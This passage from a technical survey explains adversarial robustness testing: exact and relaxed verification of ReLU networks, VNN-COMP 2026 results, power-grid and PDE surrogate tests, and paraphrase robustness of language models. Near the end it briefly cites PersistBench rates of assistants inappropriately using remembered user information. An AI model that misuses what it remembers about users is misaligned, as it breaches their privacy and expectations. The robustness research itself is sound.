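- It can feed the output of one network evaluation into another many times, which makes gradients vanish or grow out of control.

A query attack that succeeds where gradient attacks fail is a warning sign of bad gradients, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who cannot. Square Attack's lead over APGD on the network by Xiao and colleagues was one such sign. Researchers also use a checklist of five common symptoms. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass it and still appear robust because of bad gradients.

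Comparing a minimal-perturbation search with a worst-case-loss search offers little protection against bad gradients, because they send both searches in the wrong direction. A certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding the damaging perturbation.

### Encoding a network exactly

Many certificates concern ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0). Such a network is linear as long as no neuron switches between its zero and nonzero states. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes each neuron's state as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and everything else as linear constraints. A standard solver can then find the true optimum of either stress-test problem.

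A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the method. Let

z₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ − δ₂,

with h₁ = max(z₁, 0), h₂ = max(z₂, 0) and output h₁ + h₂. The output at the original input is 0, so the output deviation equals the output. Suppose each input can change by at most 0.1, which means that z₁ and z₂ both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The constraints for the first neuron are

- h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁
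- h₁ ≤ 0.2a
- h₁ ≤ z₁ + 0.2(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h₁ ≤ z₁. Since h₁ ≥ z₁ also holds, h₁ = z₁, and because h₁ ≥ 0, z₁ cannot be negative. If a = 0, h₁ must be 0 and z₁ cannot be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the neuron exactly. With the same constraints for h₂, maximising h₁ + h₂ gives a worst-case error of 0.2, reached for example at δ = (0.1, 0). The same encoding of the neurons works for the minimal-perturbation form.

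The difficulty is that k switches allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that Reluplex could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number of switches by finding neurons that cannot switch within the permitted set. For example, if z₁ also had a constant term of 0.3, it would lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and the solver could replace h₁ with z₁. Their program first computes rough bounds on each neuron, then computes tighter bounds only where they might settle whether the neuron can switch.

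This let Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, they found errors for 4.38% of test digits and proved that the rest had none. On a small convolutional network trained to be easy to verify, the program averaged 3.5 seconds per digit. When they computed the neuron bounds over all valid images instead of only the permitted ones, the average rose to 58 seconds.

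A verifier of this kind is called complete because with enough time it either finds an error or proves that none exists. With a time limit, it leaves some inputs undecided.

### Faster bounds and branching

Interval bounds are much cheaper. They follow the range of every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, write each range as a centre c and a half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

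new centre = Wc + b, and new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of the range.

In the two-neuron network, every input change has centre 0 and half-width 0.1, so z₁ and z₂ have half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.2, and their sum lies between 0 and 0.4. The upper bound of 0.4 is valid but twice the true maximum, because interval bounds do not account for the inputs the neurons share. The two neurons cannot both reach 0.2, since the first needs δ₂ = 0.1 and the second needs δ₂ = −0.1.

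Linear relaxation keeps some of that information. Between z = −0.2 and z = 0.2, the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, so h ≤ (z + 0.2)/2. Adding this inequality for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂ + 0.4)/2 = δ₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

The δ₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 0.4 to 0.3. Letting the switch a in the exact encoding take any value between 0 and 1 produces the same line.

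CROWN, a widely used method, carries such lines through the whole network. It also needs lines below the ReLU, which can be any lines through the origin with slopes from 0 to 1. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) explains how two later versions tighten the bounds. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to get the best bound. β-CROWN adds branching, which splits the problem according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative.

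Branching on both neurons closes the gap in the example. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the output is z₁ + z₂ = 2δ₁, which is at most 0.2. If only one is positive, the output equals that one, which is also at most 0.2. If neither is positive, the output is 0. The bound is now 0.2, the exact answer. A verifier can stop splitting as soon as its bound proves the network safe. With a tolerance of 0.35, the unsplit bound of 0.3 would already be enough.

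In this example, all three bounds grow in proportion to the limit, so each also gives a certified radius. The radii in the table are for a tolerance of 0.6.

| Method | Bound on the worst-case error at limit 0.1 | Radius for tolerance 0.6 is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Relaxation with branching | 0.2 | 0.30 |

A loose certificate makes the network look less safe than it is. It is the opposite mistake to that of a weak attack.

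### One query for both forms

Most verifiers answer a yes-or-no question: is there a valid perturbation of size at most ε that causes a deviation of at least τ? The answer determines both whether R(τ) ≤ ε and whether L(ε) ≥ τ, because the two forms are inverses of each other. The tester can therefore find the radius by fixing τ and varying ε, or find the worst-case error by fixing ε and varying τ.

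In the two-neuron network with a perturbation limit of 0.1, interval bounds place the worst-case error between 0 and 0.4. A query at τ = 0.2 returns yes, with a perturbation that produces an error of 0.2. Queries at 0.3 and 0.25 return no, so the three queries narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.25. Carlini and colleagues varied the perturbation size instead, starting with a range from zero to the size of the attack's perturbation.

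Bisection with an attack can go wrong because the attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. A complete verifier removes that risk if it finishes. Giraud and colleagues vary τ, and when a query times out, their procedure raises the lower end of the range and continues, so the lower end is no longer a proved bound. The upper end is still valid because the procedure lowers it only after a proof.

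A tester without a complete verifier can run two searches to bracket the radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses PGD at varying perturbation limits for the upper bound and linear relaxations for the lower bound. Neither bound alone would show how far it might be from the true radius.

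### Worst-case violations in power grids

Giraud and colleagues applied certificates to neural networks that choose operating points for electricity grids. A conventional solver finds the cheapest way to meet demand without breaking limits on voltages, generators and lines. A neural network can approximate the solver's answer thousands of times faster, but may break those limits. The output deviation here is how far the network's answer goes beyond a limit, and the permitted set is the whole operating range, where each load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

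They trained networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The largest network had three hidden layers of 250 neurons. For some networks, they added a training penalty on CROWN's bound for the worst violation. The table shows voltage violations in per-unit terms, where 1 is the nominal voltage, for the networks that predict every bus voltage.

| Grid | Training | Largest violation in 5,000 test cases | Certified bound |
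|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | ordinary | 0.00 | 3.44 |
| 57 buses | with penalty | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | ordinary | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| 118 buses | with penalty | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | ordinary | 0.13 | 2.73 |
| 300 buses | with penalty | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| 793 buses | with penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

For the ordinary 793-bus network, the true worst violation lies between 0.01 and 53 times the nominal voltage, a range too wide to be of much use to an operator. The penalty narrowed the range to between 0.05 and 0.35. The upper bound fell, but the largest violation in the test cases rose, so these results don't establish the reduction in worst-case violations that Giraud and colleagues describe. The lower bounds are also weak because they come from sampled load patterns, and an attack might have found much larger violations.

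The clearest success was for line flows on the 57-bus grid. Neither the network with ordinary training nor the one trained with the penalty broke a line limit in the test cases, so sampling could not distinguish them. The certified bound was 10.96 for the first and 0.00 for the second, so the second provably never exceeds a line limit in the operating range.

Verification had a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the looseness to these limits and expect longer runs to tighten the bounds. When they shrank the range of loads towards a single pattern, the bounds remained large for the networks that predict voltages. They attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that convert voltages into power and current. The penalty lengthened training on the 793-bus grid from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

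Interval bounds alone can handle larger grids. Tekeler and colleagues applied them to a simplified dispatch problem. The problem was written as a chain of operations like those in a neural network but involved no trained network. They bounded the best achievable economic value for grids of up to 8,316 buses with 6,289 possible line failures, taking at most 23.8 seconds per case on average. On grids of up to 617 buses, where an exact solver could finish, the gap between the bound and the exact value averaged below 4% for every grid size, and the largest single gap was 22.6%.

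### How far verifiers reach in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on common problems and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets.

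The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the relaxations and branching described above. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, shows how much harder proof is than search. It searches for counterexamples with PGD, then attempts a proof using linear relaxation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

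α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 power-grid problems. These problems are narrower than the ones Giraud and colleagues posed, because each involves changes to one load pattern and only requires determining whether a violation stays below a set threshold. The tool also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed a change to only one pixel.

Image classifiers trained for certification are still difficult to verify. Before the competition, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows two CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones.

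| Network | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network could still be more robust. The organisers chose 60 problems of varying difficulty from all six networks for the competition, and the best tool settled 38.

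A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers hid from methods such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Across the main track, the judges marked as wrong one answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT.

SobolBox, another entrant, also wrongly treats a failed search as a proof. It estimates the range of the network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, then reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, since the true range may be wider than the estimate.

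Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, so different software can give different answers for an input very close to the boundary. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets every condition with no tolerance when the judges run the network on fixed software. A counterexample whose outputs are off by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but does not count against the proof. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

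## Measuring deviation when the output is a number, a physical field or text

A network that predicts a temperature or a pressure field is almost never exactly right, even on ordinary inputs, so before starting either search, the tester has to decide how much deviation counts as a failure and which reference output to measure it from. For a classifier, a tolerance of zero on the margin suits most tests, because a label is either right or wrong.

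### Three reference outputs

Let f be the network and g the true relation between input and output, which a physical law or a trusted simulation might supply. The tester can measure the deviation of f(x + δ) from any of three outputs:

- f(x), the network's own output on the original input
- g(x), the true output for the original input
- g(x + δ), the true output for the changed input.

Suppose a heated plate settles at 20 °C plus 50 °C for each kilowatt of power, so its true temperature is 70 °C at 1.0 kW and 75 °C at 1.1 kW. A tester raises the power from 1.0 to 1.1 kW and sets a tolerance of 4 °C. The table shows the deviations for three networks.

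| Network | Output at 1.0 kW | Output at 1.1 kW | From f(x) | From g(x) | From g(x + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores the change | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Always 3 °C too high | 73 | 78 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Under the first two references, the exact network fails because it gives the correct answer, and the network that ignored the change passes. Only the recomputed true output gives the correct result for all three.

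Measuring the deviation from g(x) instead of g(x + δ) changes it by at most the change in the true output, which is 5 °C here. Measuring it from f(x) instead of g(x) changes it by at most the network's error on the original input. A fixed reference is therefore safe when both the change in the true output and the network's error are small compared with the tolerance. Image classifiers usually meet the first condition, because testers choose perturbation limits too small to change what the picture shows.

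The deviation at zero perturbation also depends on the reference. It is zero when the reference is f(x), so every input passes before the search begins. If the reference is the true output, the deviation equals the network's error on the unperturbed input, and the robustness radius is zero wherever that error already reaches the tolerance.

Testers often have recorded answers but no way to compute the correct answer for a perturbed input. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attacked networks that predict quantities such as house prices and malware risk scores. They maximised the squared error between the prediction and the recorded answer under an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.1. They acknowledge that a perturbation can change the true answer, but they did not know the function that generated the data.

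Their defence roughly estimates how much change to expect. It compares each training example with its nearest neighbour in the training data, and penalises a change in output only if the change exceeds the difference between the two examples' recorded answers. A tester without a simulator could set the tolerance the same way for perturbations no larger than the distance to that neighbour.

Some physical systems are very sensitive, so a fixed reference can be badly misleading. Near a resonance, for example, a small change in input correctly produces a large change in output. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, split the change in a network's output into two parts:

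f(x + δ) − f(x) = [g(x + δ) − g(x)] + [e(x + δ) − e(x)],

where e = f − g is the network's error. The first bracket is the correct response, so training a network to keep its output constant would suppress it along with the error.

Huang and colleagues searched for perturbations that pushed a network's output away from the fixed reference g(x), then solved the equation again for the perturbed input and measured the error from the new solution, g(x + δ). For a network that predicts how heat spreads along a rod, perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 raised the relative error from 1.2% to 54%. These are real errors, though a search aimed at the recomputed solution might have found larger ones. Their own network, StablePDENet, had an error of 2.7% on the same inputs, but they had built the perturbations to attack the other network. They describe the comparison as a common stability test, not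 a worst-case test of StablePDENet.

### Why the search needs the right reference

Scoring with the right reference is not enough if the search has pursued something else. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Yifei Sun measured how much error such a search misses. The networks take a whole function as input, such as the initial velocity at every point along a line, and return the solution of an equation. Sun defined three losses:

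- L1 is the distance from the network's own original output.
- L2 is the distance from the solver's original output.
- L3 is the distance from the solver's output for the changed input.

Sun searched separately on each loss with the same limit, then scored every resulting perturbation with L3. The table shows the average score at the smallest and largest limits for three equations. Burgers' equation is a simple model of fluid motion, Darcy flow describes seepage through a porous material, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow in general. For Darcy flow, the limit is the number of grid cells that can switch between two materials.

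| Equation | Limit | Search on L1 | Search on L2 | Search on L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy | 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy | 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, raising the limit eightfold let the L3 search find more than five times as much error. The other two searches found slightly less error than they had at the lower limit.

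A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true answer is 10x₁ + x₂, the network computes 10x₁ + 3x₂, and both original inputs are 0. The network's error is 2x₂. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the L1 search follows the direction (10, 3) and returns about (0.96, 0.29). This changes the output by 10.4, but nearly all of it is correct change, and the error is only 0.57. The L3 search returns (0, 1), with an error of 2. Because the network is exact at the original input, L2 gives the same result as L1.

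The L3 search needs the solver's output at every step and, in its full form, the gradient of that output with respect to the input. For time-dependent equations, computing this gradient means storing many intermediate states. Sun also tested versions that need less computation. One, tested on Darcy flow, used no solver and maximised how much the network's output violated the equation. Its average error stayed near 0.0245 at every limit, lower than for any other search.

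Even the full L3 search did not always find the largest error. On Darcy flow with 100 cells, it did so for 14 of 20 inputs. For the other six, another search found a permitted perturbation with a higher L3, so the full search must have stopped short of the maximum. At the largest Navier–Stokes limit, a version that used only part of the solver's gradient had a higher average than the full one.

The choice of reference also affects training. Sun trained a network for Burgers' equation on randomly perturbed inputs paired with the solutions for the original inputs. An attack then raised its loss 4.7 times as much as it raised the loss of the network without this training. Pairing random perturbations with recomputed solutions slightly reduced the attack's effect, and training on perturbations from the L3 search cut it to a third. On Darcy flow, even training with the original solutions made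 the network more robust.

### The smallest change that shifts a prediction

For a network with one numerical output, a one-sided version of the minimal-perturbation form is

minimise s(δ) over δ, subject to f(x + δ) − reference ≥ τ.

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, used this form on models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A false drowsiness reading could, for example, stop a system from telling a tired driver to take a break. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's penalty method to minimise

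‖δ‖₂ + c × max(f(x) + τ − f(x + δ), 0).

The second term becomes zero once the output has risen by τ. A binary search adjusts c over nine rounds and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

They built a second attack, which takes repeated gradient-sign steps within an ℓ∞ limit and tries 30 limits. The table compares both attacks with random noise for neural networks trained and tested on the same person, with τ = 0.2.

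| Task | Method | Success | Average rise in output | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Penalty method | 99.94% | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| Drowsiness | Sign steps | 99.54% | 0.245 | 1.73 |
| Drowsiness | Random noise | 0% | 0 | 1.87 |
| Reaction time | Penalty method | 100% | 0.200 | 3.70 |
| Reaction time | Sign steps | 99.19% | 0.220 | 7.84 |
| Reaction time | Random noise | 0% | 0 | 8.07 |

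The penalty method raised the output by almost exactly the tolerance, as a minimal-perturbation search should when the output is continuous, while the sign steps overshot the tolerance. Comparing ℓ2 sizes favours the penalty method, though, because it minimises that size directly, whereas the sign-step attack limits the largest single change.

Meng and colleagues define the problem relative to the true output, but their loss and success test both use f(x) instead. This matters because the models' root-mean-square errors before any attack ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so the tolerance of 0.2 was no larger than some models' typical error. If a prediction was 0.2 too low, a successful attack made it correct. If the reference had been the true output, any prediction already 0.2 too high would have needed no perturbation.

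### A required deviation with no perturbation size

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, tested networks that predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road. They trained another network to add fog to the photograph, and required the predicted angle to change by at least θ = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The prediction on the clear photograph, f(x), is a reasonable reference because the correct steering angle is the same in fog and the networks' typical errors on clear images, about 0.21 and 0.23 radians, are well below θ.

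The fog network minimises

0.8 × (image loss) + 0.2 × (θ − change in angle).

The image loss is lower when the fog looks real and another network can recover the clear photograph. No norm limits the pixel changes, because fog alters almost every pixel.

This formula does not enforce the required deviation. θ is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient, and a larger change in angle always lowers the loss, even beyond 0.5 radians. The attack is therefore a penalised form that penalises unrealistic fog instead of perturbation size. Replacing the last bracket with max(θ − change in angle, 0), as in the EEG attack, would restore the tolerance.

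The results fit this reading. The generated fog changed the predicted angle by an average of 1.81 radians (standard deviation 1.03) for one steering network and 1.88 (standard deviation 0.84) for the other, more than three times θ. Given that spread, the averages do not show that the predicted angle changed by at least 0.5 for every image. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report worse images with θ = 0 and slower training with θ = 1. The printed formula cannot explain either effect. Both may come from variation between runs or from code that differs from the formula.

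Training the steering networks on foggy images cut the average changes to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. But they were tested on the same kind of fog they had trained on, and a new fog generator aimed at them might cause larger changes.

### Reading one table as both forms

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy et al., 2026) tested four networks that replace a simulation of a heat exchanger. Each network takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers. On 310 unaltered test cases, the networks' average relative errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%.

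The attack could change up to k inputs. Each changed input could take any value within one standard deviation of its training average, so the incoming speed had to be between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second. The attack searched by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines them to make new ones, and retains those that change the output most. This method needs no gradients and took about two minutes per attack.

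The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the search made the output deviate by more than each tolerance. The relative deviation is the length of the change in the whole output divided by the length of the reference output.

| Tolerance | Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| 20% | NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
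| 20% | S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| 30% | MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| 30% | NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| 30% | S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 40% | MIMONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | NOMAD | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| 40% | S-DeepONet | 0 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
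| 40% | POD-DeepONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 10%, changing one input was enough in every case for three of the networks and in 87% of cases for NOMAD.

Each row shows the minimal perturbation, measured by the number of inputs changed. For S-DeepONet at a tolerance of 30%, changing one input was enough in 17.1% of cases and changing three was enough in 94.5%, so the median was two or three. The median for NOMAD was between six and ten. For the other two networks, the search failed in most cases even with ten changed inputs.

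Comparing the rows for one network within a column shows its worst-case loss. With three changed inputs, the output of S-DeepONet moved by at least 40% in 77.7% of cases. The deviation for POD-DeepONet passed 20% in 73.6% of cases and 30% in 25.2%, so its median worst deviation was between 20% and 30%. Each entry can be used for both the minimal-perturbation and worst-case-loss tests because the two are inversely related.

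The ranking of the networks depends on the limit. At tolerances of 20% and 30%, POD-DeepONet was the easiest to attack through one input and the hardest through ten. Roy and colleagues explain this by how widely each network's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. If sᵢ is the length of the Jacobian's column for input i, they compute

(sum of sᵢ)² / (sum of sᵢ²).

This number is 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally. It was about 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet, 32 for MIMONet and 31 for NOMAD. Once an attacker has changed the one input that matters to POD-DeepONet, changing other inputs has little further effect. That network also builds its output from a small set of fixed patterns, which limits how far the output can move.

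The table also shows that the search was imperfect. At a tolerance of 20%, its success rate on POD-DeepONet fell from 73.6% when it could change up to three inputs to 71.9% when it could change up to five. Any perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so in at least five of the 310 cases the search missed a perturbation it had already found.

In a separate comparison at a tolerance of 30%, the more successful method depended on the model. With ten inputs, PGD succeeded on NOMAD in 82% of cases and differential evolution in 66%. On POD-DeepONet, PGD succeeded in at most 6% of cases and differential evolution in 34%.

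Random changes did far worse, reaching at most 8.7% for any network at a tolerance of 30%, but they had only 50 tries per case. Differential evolution can evaluate up to 18,000 candidates when there are three inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the heat-exchanger percentages measure

Roy and colleagues measured deviation from f(x), the network's output on the original input. Their largest deviations, 37% to 63% depending on the network, are therefore changes in output. The 1.5% they compare these with is an error measured against the simulation, so the figures don't show that the attack raised the error from 1.5% to 63%.

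Some of the change in output may be correct, since a real heat exchanger also responds to the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid. Every successful one-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed one of those two inputs. If the output moves by 37% and the original error is 1.5%, the error on the changed input is at least 35.5% minus the change in the true solution, all measured on the same scale. Running the simulation on the changed inputs would show how much of the deviation is error.

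Rescaling an output can exaggerate its percentage change. Roy and colleagues rescale every output to run from −1 to 1 over the training data. They report pressure changes of 53% to 73%, but the training pressures span only 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so the percentages almost certainly refer to the rescaled values. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 on that scale is a 50% change, but in pascals it is a rise of only 0.2%, from about 100,808 to 101,005. An engineer would need to set the tolerance in pascals, or as a share of the pressure drop that matters.

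A single percentage for a whole field can also hide a local failure. If 100 points each have the value 100 and the network is wrong by 50 at one of them, the relative error over the field is only 5%. A tester who cares about the hottest point should measure the deviation there. When equipment has a fixed limit, a natural measure of deviation is the amount by which a prediction exceeds that limit, as in the certified bounds for power-grid networks.

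In a follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, three members of the same group measured error against the solver's output for the changed input. They used Burgers' equation and added a smooth bump to the initial velocity. The standard network's error rose from 3.27% on unaltered inputs to 12.15% under attack. Because the equation and the kind of perturbation were different, this increase does not show how much of the heat-exchanger result was error.

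Their best defence had an error of 1.21% on unaltered inputs and 0.83% under attack. For the same inputs, the worst-case error must be at least 1.21%, because the permitted perturbations include a bump of height zero, which leaves the error unchanged. Either the search missed this perturbation or the two averages cover different inputs.

### Text has no natural unit of change

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unlike a change to a pixel, a word substitution cannot be halved. A common measure of the size of a change to text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This number depends on whether the tester counts edits to characters, words or tokens.

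Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "Which of these metals is not magnetic?" removes one word but reverses the question. Rephrasing the original as "Which of these metals will a magnet fail to attract?" changes most of the words but keeps the answer. If a model answered the original question correctly, repeating that answer would be wrong after the deletion but right after the rephrasing, which is another instance of the reference problem.

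*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), a study of programming tasks, measures the size of an edit as token edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1. It recommends including short edits that change what the task requires, because a model can look robust by not responding to them. *PragWorld* (2025) tests question answering after minimal alterations to a conversation. These can also change the question, so a tester has to check what the right answer is after each one.

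Small edits can change the meaning of a text and large ones can preserve it, so testers often replace the numerical limit with a finite list of rewordings. For example, *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) prompts a language model for ten rewrites that change individual words and ten that change sentence structure. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies automatic rewording to 53,966 benchmark questions.

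The worst-case-loss form is easy to solve for a finite list of rewordings. The tester tries every rewording and records the highest loss, which is exact for that list if the model's answers don't vary from run to run. For the minimal-perturbation form, the tester picks the rewording with the smallest edit distance from the original among those that produce a wrong answer. Neither result covers wordings outside the list.

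Longer lists of rewordings make harder tests, since adding rewordings can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, but they also contain more mistakes. If each rewording has an independent 2% chance of changing the meaning, 18% of questions with ten rewordings will have at least one faulty version, as will 41% of questions with 26. A model that answers a faulty version correctly will appear to have failed.

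Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used a second language model to check for such mistakes. The software offers 68 edits, from doubled spaces to full paraphrases, and the second model judged whether each edited text kept its meaning. For edits meant to preserve meaning, an average of 67% of verdicts were "same meaning". Layout changes scored 100% and word-level changes 74%. Some low scores have other explanations, such as the judge's difficulty with structured data, but a tester can't assume that an edit preserves meaning just because its designer intended it to. Edit distance correlated only weakly with the verdicts (rank correlation −0.37).

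### Average accuracy and worst-prompt accuracy

Averaging a model's score over rewordings of a question can hide most of the failures that would be counted in a worst-case test. Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong |

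Accuracy is 75% with each wording, so average accuracy and accuracy on the worst single wording are both 75%. But the model answers only one question in four correctly under every wording, so worst-prompt accuracy, counted question by question, is 25%. This is equivalent to robust accuracy for an image classifier.

Tran found this pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Tran changed only the questions, not the answer choices. The model's answer was the choice it ranked highest, so failure again meant a positive margin. Replacing words with others that people often confuse left overall accuracy almost unchanged for every model tested, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If the tester's reference is the model's original answer, both kinds of change count as deviations, but only a change from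 right to wrong is an error.

Tran lists twelve cases in which a correct answer became wrong after the question was edited, sometimes only by a doubled space or a typing error. The judge rated each edited question as equivalent to the original. A tiny edit can therefore be enough to cause an error on some questions, but these examples do not show how common such questions are, because Tran selected the cases and did not search for the smallest damaging edit to each question.

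Other recent studies mostly report averages. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of two models by 6 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 10 points, from 84%, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on the easier questions. Both models are small and much weaker than the best systems of 2026, for which the drop may be different. Tran also cites Romanou and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy fell by up to 12% and that a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

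Rewording a prompt can also improve a model's performance. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tests five models on 120 tasks, using an original prompt and 26 paraphrases for each task. The paraphrases had more potential to raise performance than to lower it. The same kind of change could affect models differently. Changing word forms improved summarisation by 23.6% for Command R+ but reduced it by about 16% for two smaller models. The worst prompt may therefore differ between models, and a tester who tries only one fixed rewording can miss it.

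*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) comes closer to a worst-prompt result. For Llama-2-13b-chat, an older model, the best of several equivalent prompts could score twice as high as the worst. Another model scored the free-form answers, so the scores do not measure how many questions Llama answered correctly. A tester using these scores would again need to set a tolerance, such as the smallest loss of quality a user would notice.

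The same work finds that the worst paraphrases tend to lie further from the original in the model's hidden space, the space of the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Testers could measure perturbation size as distance in this space, which would allow gradient searches. But a point in hidden space may not correspond to any sentence, so they would still have to find real wording with a similar effect.

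Some newer models look more stable. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, compares failure rates before and after paraphrasing 50 samples. The rate of inappropriate use of memories from unrelated topics went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. A stable rate does not prove that the individual answers were stable. Claude's failures went from 18 to 17, which could happen if only one sample's result changed or if as many as 35 did.

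## Which form serves an attacker and which an assessor

In the simplest pairing, the minimal-perturbation form serves the attacker and the worst-case-loss form serves the assessor. A spammer wants to get an email past a filter with as few edits as possible, because each edit weakens the message. An engineer who has to approve a network knows how inaccurate its sensors can be and wants to find the largest error that could result.

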